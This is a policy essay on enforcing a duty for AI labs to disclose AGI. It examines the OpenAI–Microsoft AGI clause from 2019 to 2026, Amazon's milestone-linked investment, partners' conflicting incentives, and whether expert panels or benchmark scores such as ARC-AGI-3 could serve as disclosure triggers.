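# Enforcing a duty to disclose AGI on AI labs with major commercial partners

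## What a duty to disclose AGI would be, and why the partner matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a name for AI that can do most of what people can do. The best-known definition, from OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). GeekWire, reporting on one of OpenAI's deals, described AGI as a loosely defined point at which AI matches or exceeds human reasoning across a wide range of tasks. A system might meet GeekWire's description but be unable to do a job, and so not meet OpenAI's. The difference matters because nobody can show that a company kept quiet about AGI without an agreed way to tell when AGI arrived.

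A disclosure duty is a legal or contractual obligation to tell a named recipient a specified fact by a deadline. As of December 2026, no law appears to require an AI lab to announce that it has built AGI. One well-known contract, between OpenAI and Microsoft, had a term that depended on an AGI declaration, but the companies dropped it in April 2026, and Exame (2026) pointed out that this left OpenAI with no formal obligation to announce AGI. A duty to disclose AGI would therefore still have to be written into a law or contract.

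### The parts of a duty

A duty to disclose AGI must specify a trigger, a duty-holder, a recipient, a deadline, a check and a sanction. The trigger is the event or measurement that brings the duty into force. Once it occurs, the duty-holder must tell the recipient by the deadline. The check is a way for someone else to establish whether the trigger occurred, and the sanction is the penalty for failing to disclose.

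A contract with most of these parts already exists. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI and committed to a further $35 billion. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, includes the agreement for the second sum. The trigger is a "Mandatory Funding Event", and Amazon blacked out its definition. OpenAI, the duty-holder, must give written notice to an Amazon subsidiary, the recipient, within two business days of the event. Amazon must buy all the remaining shares five business days after receiving the notice. Each day the notice is late postpones Amazon's payment date by one day. Either side can ask a Delaware court to make the other perform. Money damages are capped at the unpaid part of the commitment unless there was fraud or wilful misconduct.

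Verification is the weakest part, at least in the text that Amazon published. OpenAI's chief executive or chief financial officer certifies at closing that the company has kept its promises. If anyone outside OpenAI has to confirm that the milestone was reached, the term requiring it is redacted.

The contract can rely on a weak sanction because OpenAI receives $35 billion by disclosing AGI. A duty to tell a regulator would usually give a lab a reason to stay silent, since reporting a very capable model invites questions, inspections and perhaps a delay to its release. The Amazon agreement is therefore good evidence that lawyers can draft a two-day notice clause, but weak evidence that a lab would obey one against its own interests.

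It is unclear whether the hidden trigger has anything to do with AGI. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* relayed a claim by The Information, which Reuters could not verify, that the money could depend on an AGI milestone or a stock-market listing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that the Amazon deal has no AGI clause. That reading seems premature, because a deal could pay out when AGI is reached without stopping then.

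### A hypothetical lab

The rest is easier to follow with one case in hand. This lab is hypothetical, though some of its numbers come from real deals.

The lab has a run rate of $70 billion (recent revenue scaled up to a full year, not audited annual revenue). One commercial partner owns 27 percent of it, about the stake that Exame reported for Microsoft in OpenAI. The partner also supplies the lab's computing, resells its models, and must pay the lab $35 billion once a model reaches a capability milestone set in their contract. On 1 March, an unreleased model passes the agreed threshold. The lab plans to release it on 1 September.

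That leaves 184 days in which the lab has the model and its customers do not. During that time, the lab can use the model internally ("internal deployment"), including to build the next one. At its revenue run rate, it would also take in roughly $35 billion from customers paying for weaker models.

### Four recipients

Four parties might claim a right to hear about 1 March. The partner has a payment to make and data centers to plan. A regulator could inspect the model or prepare for its effects. Investors, including the lab's other shareholders and the partner's own, would want to know what their shares are worth. The public has to live with the results and elects the people who make the rules.

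News given to one of them does not automatically reach the rest. Under terms like Amazon's, the partner would hear within two business days and pay about a week later, but it could not freely pass the news on. The two companies in the Amazon deal also signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement in 2023, and the Amazon agreement gives outsiders no right to enforce its terms.

Investors might see a payment without learning the reason for it, and this has more or less happened. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reported that Amazon paid $13.7 billion of the later commitment in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion some time after 30 June. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain the payments. Amazon was free to buy early, so the payments do not prove that a milestone was met. The first payment looks voluntary, because a mandatory funding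 notice would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, unless some legal limit forced it to split the purchase. The second could have been voluntary or mandatory, and an Amazon shareholder could not tell which from the accounts.

A lab can also tell a regulator something without telling the public. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) sort what labs should reveal about in-house models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They distinguish public documents, such as system cards (the technical summaries that labs publish with a model), from private periodic reports to authorities.

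The public usually learns about a model when it is released. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed a transparency framework under which companies would publish a system card when they deploy a new model or add a substantial new capability to an existing one. If the hypothetical lab followed that rule exactly, the public would read about the model on 1 September, about six months after the partner.

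### What the partner wants

A lab's commercial partner can be an investor, a computing supplier, a distributor, or all three, and each role gives it different reasons to want AGI disclosed early, late or never. For example, OpenAI and Amazon announced in February 2026 that Amazon would invest $50 billion, supply computing, and become the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents. OpenAI said the computing would amount to about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, under a deal that expands an existing contract by $100 billion over eight years.

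An investor wants to learn about AGI early, and preferably to be the only one told. Amazon's agreement let it buy the remaining shares at a set price at any time before a listing, and such an option is worth most to a holder who knows about a breakthrough before the market does. The same investor may want everyone else to find out late. If it will owe money when the milestone is reached and doubts that the model will earn enough to justify the payment, it may also hope that nobody ever declares the threshold passed. And if it expects a public announcement to lead the government to order a pause, keeping quiet protects the value of its stake.

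A computing supplier benefits from early notice because a lab that starts running a far better model in-house may suddenly want many more chips, and data centers take a long time to build. But a pause would leave the supplier with idle machines, which gives it a reason to prefer that a regulator hear late or not at all.

What a licensee or reseller wants depends almost entirely on the terms of its license. A reseller with rights to the new model wants time to prepare its products and sales staff. It does not want its customers to hear about the model months before the release, because some would stop buying the current one and wait. A licensee whose rights end at AGI has the strongest reason of all to want AGI never to be declared. Microsoft was in roughly that position under the old clause in its agreement with OpenAI.

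Partners often back more than one lab, which further complicates disclosure. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) found in Amazon's quarterly report that on 31 March 2026 Amazon carried $32.0 billion of preferred stock in Anthropic, plus convertible notes with an estimated fair value of $42.2 billion. If a lab in OpenAI's position told Amazon about a breakthrough, it would be telling a large shareholder of its competitor. A lab might reasonably want to tell such a partner as little as the contract allows.

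So relying on the hypothetical partner is a poor substitute for a public duty to disclose. The partner will probably know first, but it has conflicting interests, and few of them favor a prompt public announcement.

### Where the law stood in December 2026

Existing laws deal with risks and serious incidents. A lab could comply with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI without ever stating that it has AGI.

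Recent proposals in Washington come closer to a duty to disclose AGI, mostly by addressing AI that helps to build AI. In August 2026 two members of the House introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would let federal evaluators ask labs how much of their development work AI does without human review. Participation would stay voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation went further, proposing a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). By 1 December Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to make labs disclose any recursive self-improvement and undergo audits of it. Recursive self-improvement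 here means using AI to create further AI while people do little of the work. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the bill as still in progress, and Trahan's Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes.

### The case for a duty

The idea that a lab should disclose a capability when it first finds it is older than these bills. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, stated it early and clearly in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, and wrote about the measures they both supported. The first is that the public should be told when a frontier lab first observes that it has reached a novel and major capability, as measured by the lab's own safety plan. The lab would disclose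 that it had reached the capability but not how, and the federal AI Safety Institute could pass the news on without naming the lab.

Of the six parts, the article's proposal includes a trigger, a duty-holder and a recipient, but no deadline or penalty. The lab's own plan defines the trigger. The article also proposes protections for whistleblowers, which might serve as a partial check. The practical effect on the hypothetical lab would still be large, because the public would hear in March.

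Ball and Kokotajlo base their case on who gets to decide. They thought it conceivable that labs could build systems capable of changing the world "more or less entirely in secret", and that afterwards only the companies and perhaps a few senior officials would know. Voters who do not know what exists may back ill-informed laws, or fail to back a law that is needed. The argument has since spread. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* counts both men, along with the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, in a growing coalition for transparency.

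The argument depends on labs having powerful models that outsiders cannot see, and there is decent support for that. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) cites mounting evidence that companies already use systems internally, sometimes long before release, and that they may have strategic and economic reasons never to release their best ones. A rule tied to release would not cover a model that is never released. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that without mandatory reporting of capabilities, a lab could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before government officials knew it existed.

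### The case against

Companies will probably object first that disclosure would expose trade secrets. This is the easiest objection to answer, because disclosing only that a model has passed a threshold reveals very little about how the lab did it.

National security is a harder problem. After an announcement in March, every foreign intelligence service would know which company to break into and have six months to do it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes that labs publicly report only whether a model crosses a threshold and give the details in confidence to a trusted government body, which would write a public summary. This would protect the details, but if even the fact that a model crossed the threshold is too sensitive to publish, only the lab and a few officials would know, which is the outcome Ball and Kokotajlo wanted to prevent.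 Anyone designing a duty to disclose has to trade off, to some extent, the risk of espionage against the risk of leaving the knowledge with a few people, and does so by choosing who receives the disclosure.

Disclosure could also intensify racing between labs, because rivals who learn that a threshold is within reach may spend more and test less to get there themselves. Leaving out the lab's name would not help much, since knowing that anyone has done it spurs the others on. But rivals may well find out anyway through staff who change jobs or through a shared partner, and then secrecy mostly keeps the news from governments and the public. We can only guess how much a formal announcement would add to the race.

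The last objection is false alarms, and it may be the most serious in practice. *The Closing Window*, which favors mandatory reporting, concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that it is hard to turn a test score into a level of risk. If the threshold were too low, people would learn to ignore the announcements, and one wrong announcement from a lab this size could move markets and governments without cause. The partner's money makes this worse, because a lab that collects $35 billion when its model passes has a motive to count a borderline result as a pass, and a partner that would rather not pay has a motive to dispute it.

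## The OpenAI and Microsoft AGI clause, 2019 to 2026

For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on OpenAI not having built AGI. The two companies changed the rules for deciding whether it had, then dropped them in April 2026. A great deal of money depended on the clause, and it is the closest thing to a working AGI disclosure rule that a lab and its main partner have had, though nobody designed it to keep the public informed.

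### A license that stopped at AGI

The clause first appeared publicly as a few words in OpenAI's July 2019 announcement of Microsoft's first $1 billion investment. OpenAI (2019) wrote that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercializing them. OpenAI did not explain who would decide that a system had become AGI. It described AGI loosely, as a system that could master a field to world-expert level and master more fields than any one human.

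The signed contract had a different definition, which stayed private until the 36-page agreement became a public exhibit in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) relayed that the contract defined AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter. Outsiders might have guessed this before the trial, but they could not check it.

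Microsoft accepted that it might lose access just when the technology became most valuable. The risk was probably tolerable because Microsoft expected to earn its money elsewhere. In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found among the court filings, chief financial officer Amy Hood told colleagues that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. OpenAI got capital and computing power, and kept the technology it cared about most out of the deal.

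The public could see very little of this. The same filings show that the companies closed another investment, of up to $2 billion, in March 2021 and did not disclose it until January 2023. Outsiders therefore should not expect to hear promptly about a change to a license.

### The board decides

OpenAI later said that its nonprofit board, which then had six members, would determine when the company had "attained AGI". VentureBeat reported that any such system would fall outside Microsoft's license and other commercial terms. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler adds that the board was to decide in consultation with Microsoft, and he calls the arrangement a huge conflict of interest because OpenAI's own board could cut off Microsoft. No published term gave Microsoft a vote or an appeal, so it would probably have had to sue if it disagreed.

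The board had a lot of formal power, but it might not have known when to use it. Two of its members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned from screenshots on social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, according to testimony that GeekWire reviewed. Altman answered that ChatGPT was a "research preview" built on existing technology, and that the board had talked for months about a chat product. He acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the board about the launch. Even on his account, a board that relied on management for information could easily have missed an unreleased model, in which case it could not have declared that model AGI.

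Microsoft stood to lose most from a declaration of AGI, and it also had some influence over who sat on the board that would make one. After the board fired Altman in November 2023, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and two of his senior colleagues gave Altman their views on candidates for a new board. Nadella testified that he objected to two people because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that OpenAI could have ignored him. GeekWire reported from the courtroom that one person he suggested later joined the board. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone raised the AGI clause at the time.

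The published description of the board's role did not require the board to look for AGI, to decide by any date, or to announce its decision.

### The $100 billion test

In a December 2024 report that Willison quotes, The Information described a very different definition of AGI, from an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave to investors.

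The figure came from OpenAI's structure at the time, which capped what each investor could earn. On this test, Microsoft would keep its license until OpenAI had systems that could earn enough to pay the early investors in full. The test makes sense as a commercial bargain but is a poor way to detect AGI, because a mediocre product with a billion customers might pass and a brilliant unreleased system might fail.

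The word "ability" removes much of what would make a test based on profit easier to apply than one based on intelligence. Suppose the hypothetical lab had this test in its contract. On 1 March its new model has earned nothing. To declare AGI, the lab would have to argue that the model could earn $100 billion in profit, which requires forecasting prices, customers, computing costs and competitors over several years. The partner could hire its own economists to produce a lower forecast. The lab's $70 billion revenue run rate would not resolve the dispute, since a lab can have enormous revenue and no profit.

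The profit threshold for AGI may also have been rising. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion. Nadella confirmed the figures in testimony, and GeekWire reported that a footnote described a 20 percent annual increase starting in 2025. If the AGI test followed the same caps, Microsoft stood to collect most of the profits that counted toward it. Four increases of 20 percent would then have raised Microsoft's part alone to about $190 billion, so OpenAI's systems would have had to be able to earn more the longer the company took.

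The test favored Microsoft. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was, if anything, more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI. The public learned of the test from a press report about a year or more after the companies agreed on it. It is unclear whether the test replaced the 2019 definition or applied alongside it.

### Reasons to speak and reasons to doubt

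Under the clause, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft from delaying the declaration. According to Fortune (2024), reaching AGI would change everything to OpenAI's advantage, because the new system would fall outside Microsoft's license.

In one respect this is a good design for disclosure. As under the Amazon agreement, the lab would profit from disclosing AGI, but here Microsoft also had a reason to test the claim because it had billions of dollars at stake. Few regulators could match Microsoft's lawyers, engineers and motivation.

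But OpenAI could also benefit from the power to declare AGI without using it. A threat to cut Microsoft off was useful in negotiations, while an actual declaration would have invited a lawsuit and heavy government attention. Fortune made a similar point about OpenAI's five-level scale of AI progress, which the press had just learned of in July 2024. OpenAI was saying it was on the verge of level 2, and Fortune suggested that this was a comfortable claim because it showed the company was not lagging and avoided a loaded term that might frighten people.

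The threat seems to have mattered in 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives, including Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. According to OODA Loop's summary of the report, Nadella was skeptical and Microsoft wanted the clause removed. Slashdot's *What is AGI?* described the negotiations as acrimonious, partly because the companies could not agree on what AGI meant. Nadella had dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" on a podcast that February. In August, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder.

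None of these statements is good evidence about how capable OpenAI's models were. Because a declaration of AGI was worth billions of dollars, executives who said AGI was near were also negotiating, as were those who called the idea nonsense.

The dispute may also have affected what OpenAI published. TMCnet, a technology trade site, reported that an internal OpenAI paper called "Five Levels of AGI" had become central to the talks. The account is second-hand and thin on detail, so it deserves limited weight, but the motive it suggests is plausible. Microsoft could have held OpenAI to a published scale. If OpenAI's own researchers had placed its best model at level 2 or 3, the board would have had trouble declaring AGI soon afterwards. A clause that rewards a lab for announcing AGI can therefore give it a reason to withhold research on how to measure progress toward AGI.

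OpenAI never declared that it had achieved AGI. The two companies resolved the matter by rewriting their contract, and no public record has surfaced of a lawsuit between them over the clause.

### The expert panel

On 28 October 2025 the companies announced new terms. According to the text published by OpenAI (2025), if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would then have to verify it. GeekWire instead described the panel as making the declaration itself.

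In return for approving OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. It kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". It could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Fortune (2025) judged that Microsoft appeared to have won significant concessions. However, Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

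Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, the confidential methods used to develop its models, had a separate end date. They would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's definition of research methods included models intended only for internal deployment. Microsoft therefore had a contractual claim on those models, and a verified AGI declaration would have ended that claim.

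Under the October 2025 terms, declaring AGI could leave the hypothetical lab's partner with less access to the new model for several months than if the lab had stayed silent. The partner would have rights to the model from 1 March, while the model was still in-house. If the lab declared AGI in April and a panel agreed in June, the partner would then lose its research rights. On the published wording, it would have to wait until the release on 1 September to get the model back as a product.

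OpenAI still had good reasons to declare AGI. A verified declaration would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and Azure's exclusive hold on OpenAI's API, which developers use to build on its models. It would also end the revenue share, which Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put at roughly 20 percent. If the hypothetical lab paid its partner 20 percent of a $70 billion run rate, the partner would receive $14 billion a year, or about $7 billion between 1 March and 1 September. To keep that revenue, a partner would willingly spend a few million dollars on experts to slow a panel down. Field (2025) argued in *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* that the deal put OpenAI under an entirely new level of pressure to achieve AGI.

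The panel improved on the board in one respect, because a body outside OpenAI would have had to agree before Microsoft lost anything. Neither company appears to have published the panel's membership, criteria or procedure, so there is very little else to assess. Transformer noted at the time that it was unclear how verification would work or what definition the panel would use. Siegler wondered how a panel could define AGI when the companies could not, and asked who was on it. The published terms also didn't specify who would appoint and pay the experts, whether they could run their own tests on the model, how long they could take, or whether anyone would publish their answer. Each of these would affect the panel's independence. For example, a panel that saw only the results OpenAI chose to show it could do little to verify OpenAI's claim independently.

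Even an excellent panel could have acted only after OpenAI declared AGI. It could have caught a false claim, which was what Microsoft needed, but if OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet, the panel would never have met. Microsoft might well have known about the model through its research rights, but it had no reason to force a declaration that would cost it money. The main purpose of a duty to disclose is to prevent such silence, and the October terms let OpenAI decide whether to declare AGI.

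### From "unchanged" to gone

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced its deal with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement. The companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same, as did Microsoft's exclusive license and the revenue share (OpenAI, 2026). Neither company published the definition at the time, so the public learned only that a definition existed and had not changed.

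Two months later, new terms dated 27 April 2026 ended the arrangement. Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft (2026) posted the same terms.

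The announcement does not contain the term AGI, which is striking given how well known the clause was. Willison inferred that the clause had ended from a five-word phrase about technology progress in a bullet point, and The Verge came to the same conclusion. They are very likely right, since the license has a fixed end date and the payments do not depend on technical progress, so declaring AGI would affect neither.

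OpenAI could now sell through Microsoft's rivals, and its payments to Microsoft were capped. The Information reported the cap as $38 billion, according to GeekWire. In exchange, OpenAI gave up its power to end the payments early by declaring AGI, as well as the revenue share Microsoft had been paying it. Microsoft gave up exclusivity and got a license that an AGI declaration could not interrupt. Neither announcement covered Microsoft's rights to research methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft still has a claim on models that OpenAI uses only in-house.

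A declaration of AGI no longer had any contractual effect, and there was nothing to contest. The public lost the one commercial event that might have forced open discussion of whether AGI had been achieved. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) treated the change as ending a formal obligation, which probably overstates the earlier terms. Under the published versions, OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI and faced consequences if it did, but it had no duty or deadline to do so.

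### What came out at the trial

Musk's case against OpenAI was in court when the clause ended. The next day, he testified that the founders had meant OpenAI's for-profit arm to cease to exist once AGI was "figured out" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI disputes his account of its origins. If he is right, under the early plan AGI would have ended the whole for-profit arm, not just one partner's license.

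The trial did not settle what the clause meant because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept it to a different question. She told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and that they had to decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. She also barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. The Information observed that AGI had been ever-present in the trial but had not been discussed directly.

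The trial's main contribution was to make the 2019 contract public, along with the emails and testimony about Microsoft's influence, at about the time the clause stopped mattering. It produced no ruling on whether any OpenAI system met the definition or what evidence would show that one did, so a future court asked to enforce an AGI clause would have almost nothing to build on.

### Why the companies dropped it

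The companies gave ordinary commercial reasons. They wrote that they wanted to simplify the partnership, that the new terms rested on "flexibility, certainty, and a focus on delivering the benefits of AI broadly", and that greater predictability would help them build and operate at scale.

This is believable, because a clause that could move billions of dollars based on an undefined word makes it harder to plan data centers or prepare for a stock-market listing. While the clause was still in force, Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* warned that the opaque terms and the sums at stake made a contractual dispute "almost inevitable". The two companies might well have preferred to remove the clause rather than risk that dispute.

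The immediate trigger was apparently OpenAI's plan to offer products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft worried would violate the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella then negotiated the changes personally over a few weeks, according to a report by The Information summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. By that account, the AGI clause was one item in a deal over where OpenAI could sell its software.

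Exame argued that AGI had gone from a contractual milestone to an idea that mattered almost solely as narrative. It also argued that OpenAI, which began with a public promise to build safe and broadly beneficial AI, was moving closer to the logic of a traditional technology company. Both points could hold even if the companies wanted only predictability, and the public's loss would be the same.

### What a private contract can enforce

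The clause was somewhat useful while it lasted. It forced two well-informed companies to argue about what would count as AGI, and in 2025 it led them to require outside verification, which no law had imposed. A contract can do this because each party monitors the other at its own expense to protect its money.

The clause was weak because OpenAI and Microsoft could delete it, as they did, without anyone else's consent. No published term gave a regulator, a court or the public a chance to object. The two companies had already amended their agreement freely, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counted the April change as at least the third since the start of 2025. OpenAI traded away its right to declare AGI for something it wanted more.

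A clear, measurable trigger would have reduced the arguments over the clause, but it probably would not have saved it if the dispute over Amazon's cloud was what reopened the contract. The parties can bargain away a precise trigger as easily as a vague one, and perhaps more easily, since both can work out what it is worth. An AGI trigger in a private contract will last only as long as at least one party prefers keeping it to whatever the other offers for its removal.

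Private contracts are therefore a weak place to put a duty meant to benefit outsiders. For such a duty to last, someone other than the lab and its partner would need the power to block amendments, through either a law or a right in the contract itself. Suppose the hypothetical lab and its partner had agreed to tell a regulator within two days of the model passing its threshold. On 28 February, with the test due the next morning, they could sign an amendment removing that promise, and the regulator would have no claim against either.

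## Which event would trigger the duty

If capability arrives by degrees, a duty to disclose AGI that begins on its "discovery" has no start date. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman said OpenAI started out expecting a point in time that everyone would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". By March 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, OpenAI was describing the first AGI as just one point along a series of increasingly useful systems.

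What a model can do also depends on its harness, the software that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers from one step to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model improved this way without new training. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for AI agents, claims a bigger gain on the same benchmark, from 30.16 percent to 99.95 percent, by running Opus 5, which Anthropic had already released, in its own harness. If the claim holds up, other people's work enabled the model to pass a test it had failed at release, and Anthropic may not have been the first to know.

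A lab can also misjudge what it has built. Brockman said that OpenAI had to pay about 200 people to try ChatGPT before its launch, and that its popularity surprised him. By contrast, he recalled that the staff could tell from their first conversation with GPT-4 that it would change the world. He said it finished training around August 2022 and was released to the public the following March, a gap about as long as the hypothetical lab's.

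A workable trigger must be an event that the lab can detect and an outsider can check. The duty must also require the lab to test for it. If the duty covered only results the lab already had, the hypothetical lab could have postponed its 1 March test to August and owed no report until then.

### A definition that people apply

One kind of trigger is a one-sentence definition of AGI, with someone appointed to decide whether a system meets it. The old clause between OpenAI and Microsoft worked this way, except when it relied on a $100 billion profit test. OpenAI's board was the first to hold the role, and an expert panel later replaced it. The advantage of this approach is that people can weigh everything a system does, which no single test can. But without published criteria, two honest panels could have reached opposite conclusions about the same model.

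OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 showed how such a trigger might work in practice. That Sunday, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI, as PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer* reported. Brockman said in the interview he recorded before the launch that in some ways "we're into the AGI era now". He could not say which model had begun it, but he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

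*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, also quotes Brockman: "For me personally, I do think we're there". Stratechery's lightly edited transcript does not contain that line, so whether OpenAI's president declared AGI in September depends partly on which account one reads. Under the October 2025 terms with Microsoft, lawyers might have spent months on that question, but by September the clause was gone and the remark had no contractual consequences for OpenAI.

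Huang had made a similar announcement in March. Fortune (2026) reported that he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved, after Fridman proposed the unusual test of whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. TechSpot noted that on an earnings call Huang had also called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. He has an interest in enthusiasm about AI because Nvidia sells the chips. According to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the day of Huang's September post. If the duty relied on a prominent executive's judgment, it would have begun at least twice in about six months or not at all, depending on which executive's judgment counted.

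An impartial panel would remove the conflict of interest but would still have to choose a definition of AGI. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of machine intelligence, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. A system that already knew how to do most jobs but learned new ones slowly might meet the charter's definition but not ARC Prize's. ARC Prize's definition might also cover a fast learner that knew no accounting or law and so fell short of the charter's.

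The AGI Society noted that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so it checked Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. They include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which it must do jobs that people are paid to do. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten tasks and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The society concluded that "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". It had to use evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game, and it found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities, so a panel that met in September would have had to start by running tests.

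### A benchmark score

A contract can name a test and the score that triggers the duty, which would seem to solve these problems. One such test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of turn-based games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and humans can solve every game.

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide which notes to carry forward. The "Provider Adapter" uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra also used fewer actions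 than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

The full results range even more widely, with Astra scoring 17.5 percent on the standard harness at low reasoning effort. Suppose the hypothetical lab's contract had set the threshold at 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 but did not specify the set-up. The lab would use the adapter and report 99.9 percent if it wanted to collect $35 billion from its partner, or use the standard harness at low effort and report 17.5 percent if it wanted to avoid having to notify a regulator. Both figures would be true of the same model. Choosing the adapter would not be cheating in any ordinary sense, since TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that it relies on documented features any developer can use.

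Naming one harness in the contract would work only for a while. Brockman said some instructions OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written to guide earlier models now make Astra perform worse. A harness that suits this year's models may likewise understate what next year's can do. It would be better to require the highest score the lab gets with any set-up it uses itself, along with a score from a standard set-up for comparison. The contract could also require the lab to test again when its tools improve. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score.

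Scores can also change after they are published. TNW relayed Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call re-running tests until the number improves "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because engineers are still changing the set-up. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points. Noise of that size is tolerable in marketing but could decide a $35 billion payment.

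A test-based trigger would most likely give a false alarm when a model does extremely well on the test but is ordinary elsewhere. ARC Prize wrote of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games in its test are closed-ended, follow fixed rules and lack the complexity of the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop said there was not yet the evidence to call it AGI. Other results support their caution. TNW reported that Astra only matched its predecessor's score of 61 on the broad index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis was using at the launch, and did worse than its predecessor on a test weighted toward economically valuable tasks. That second test is arguably closer to OpenAI's own definition of AGI than any puzzle game. Artificial Analysis replaced its index with a harder version the day after the launch, so a contract that cited the index would also have needed to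 specify the version.

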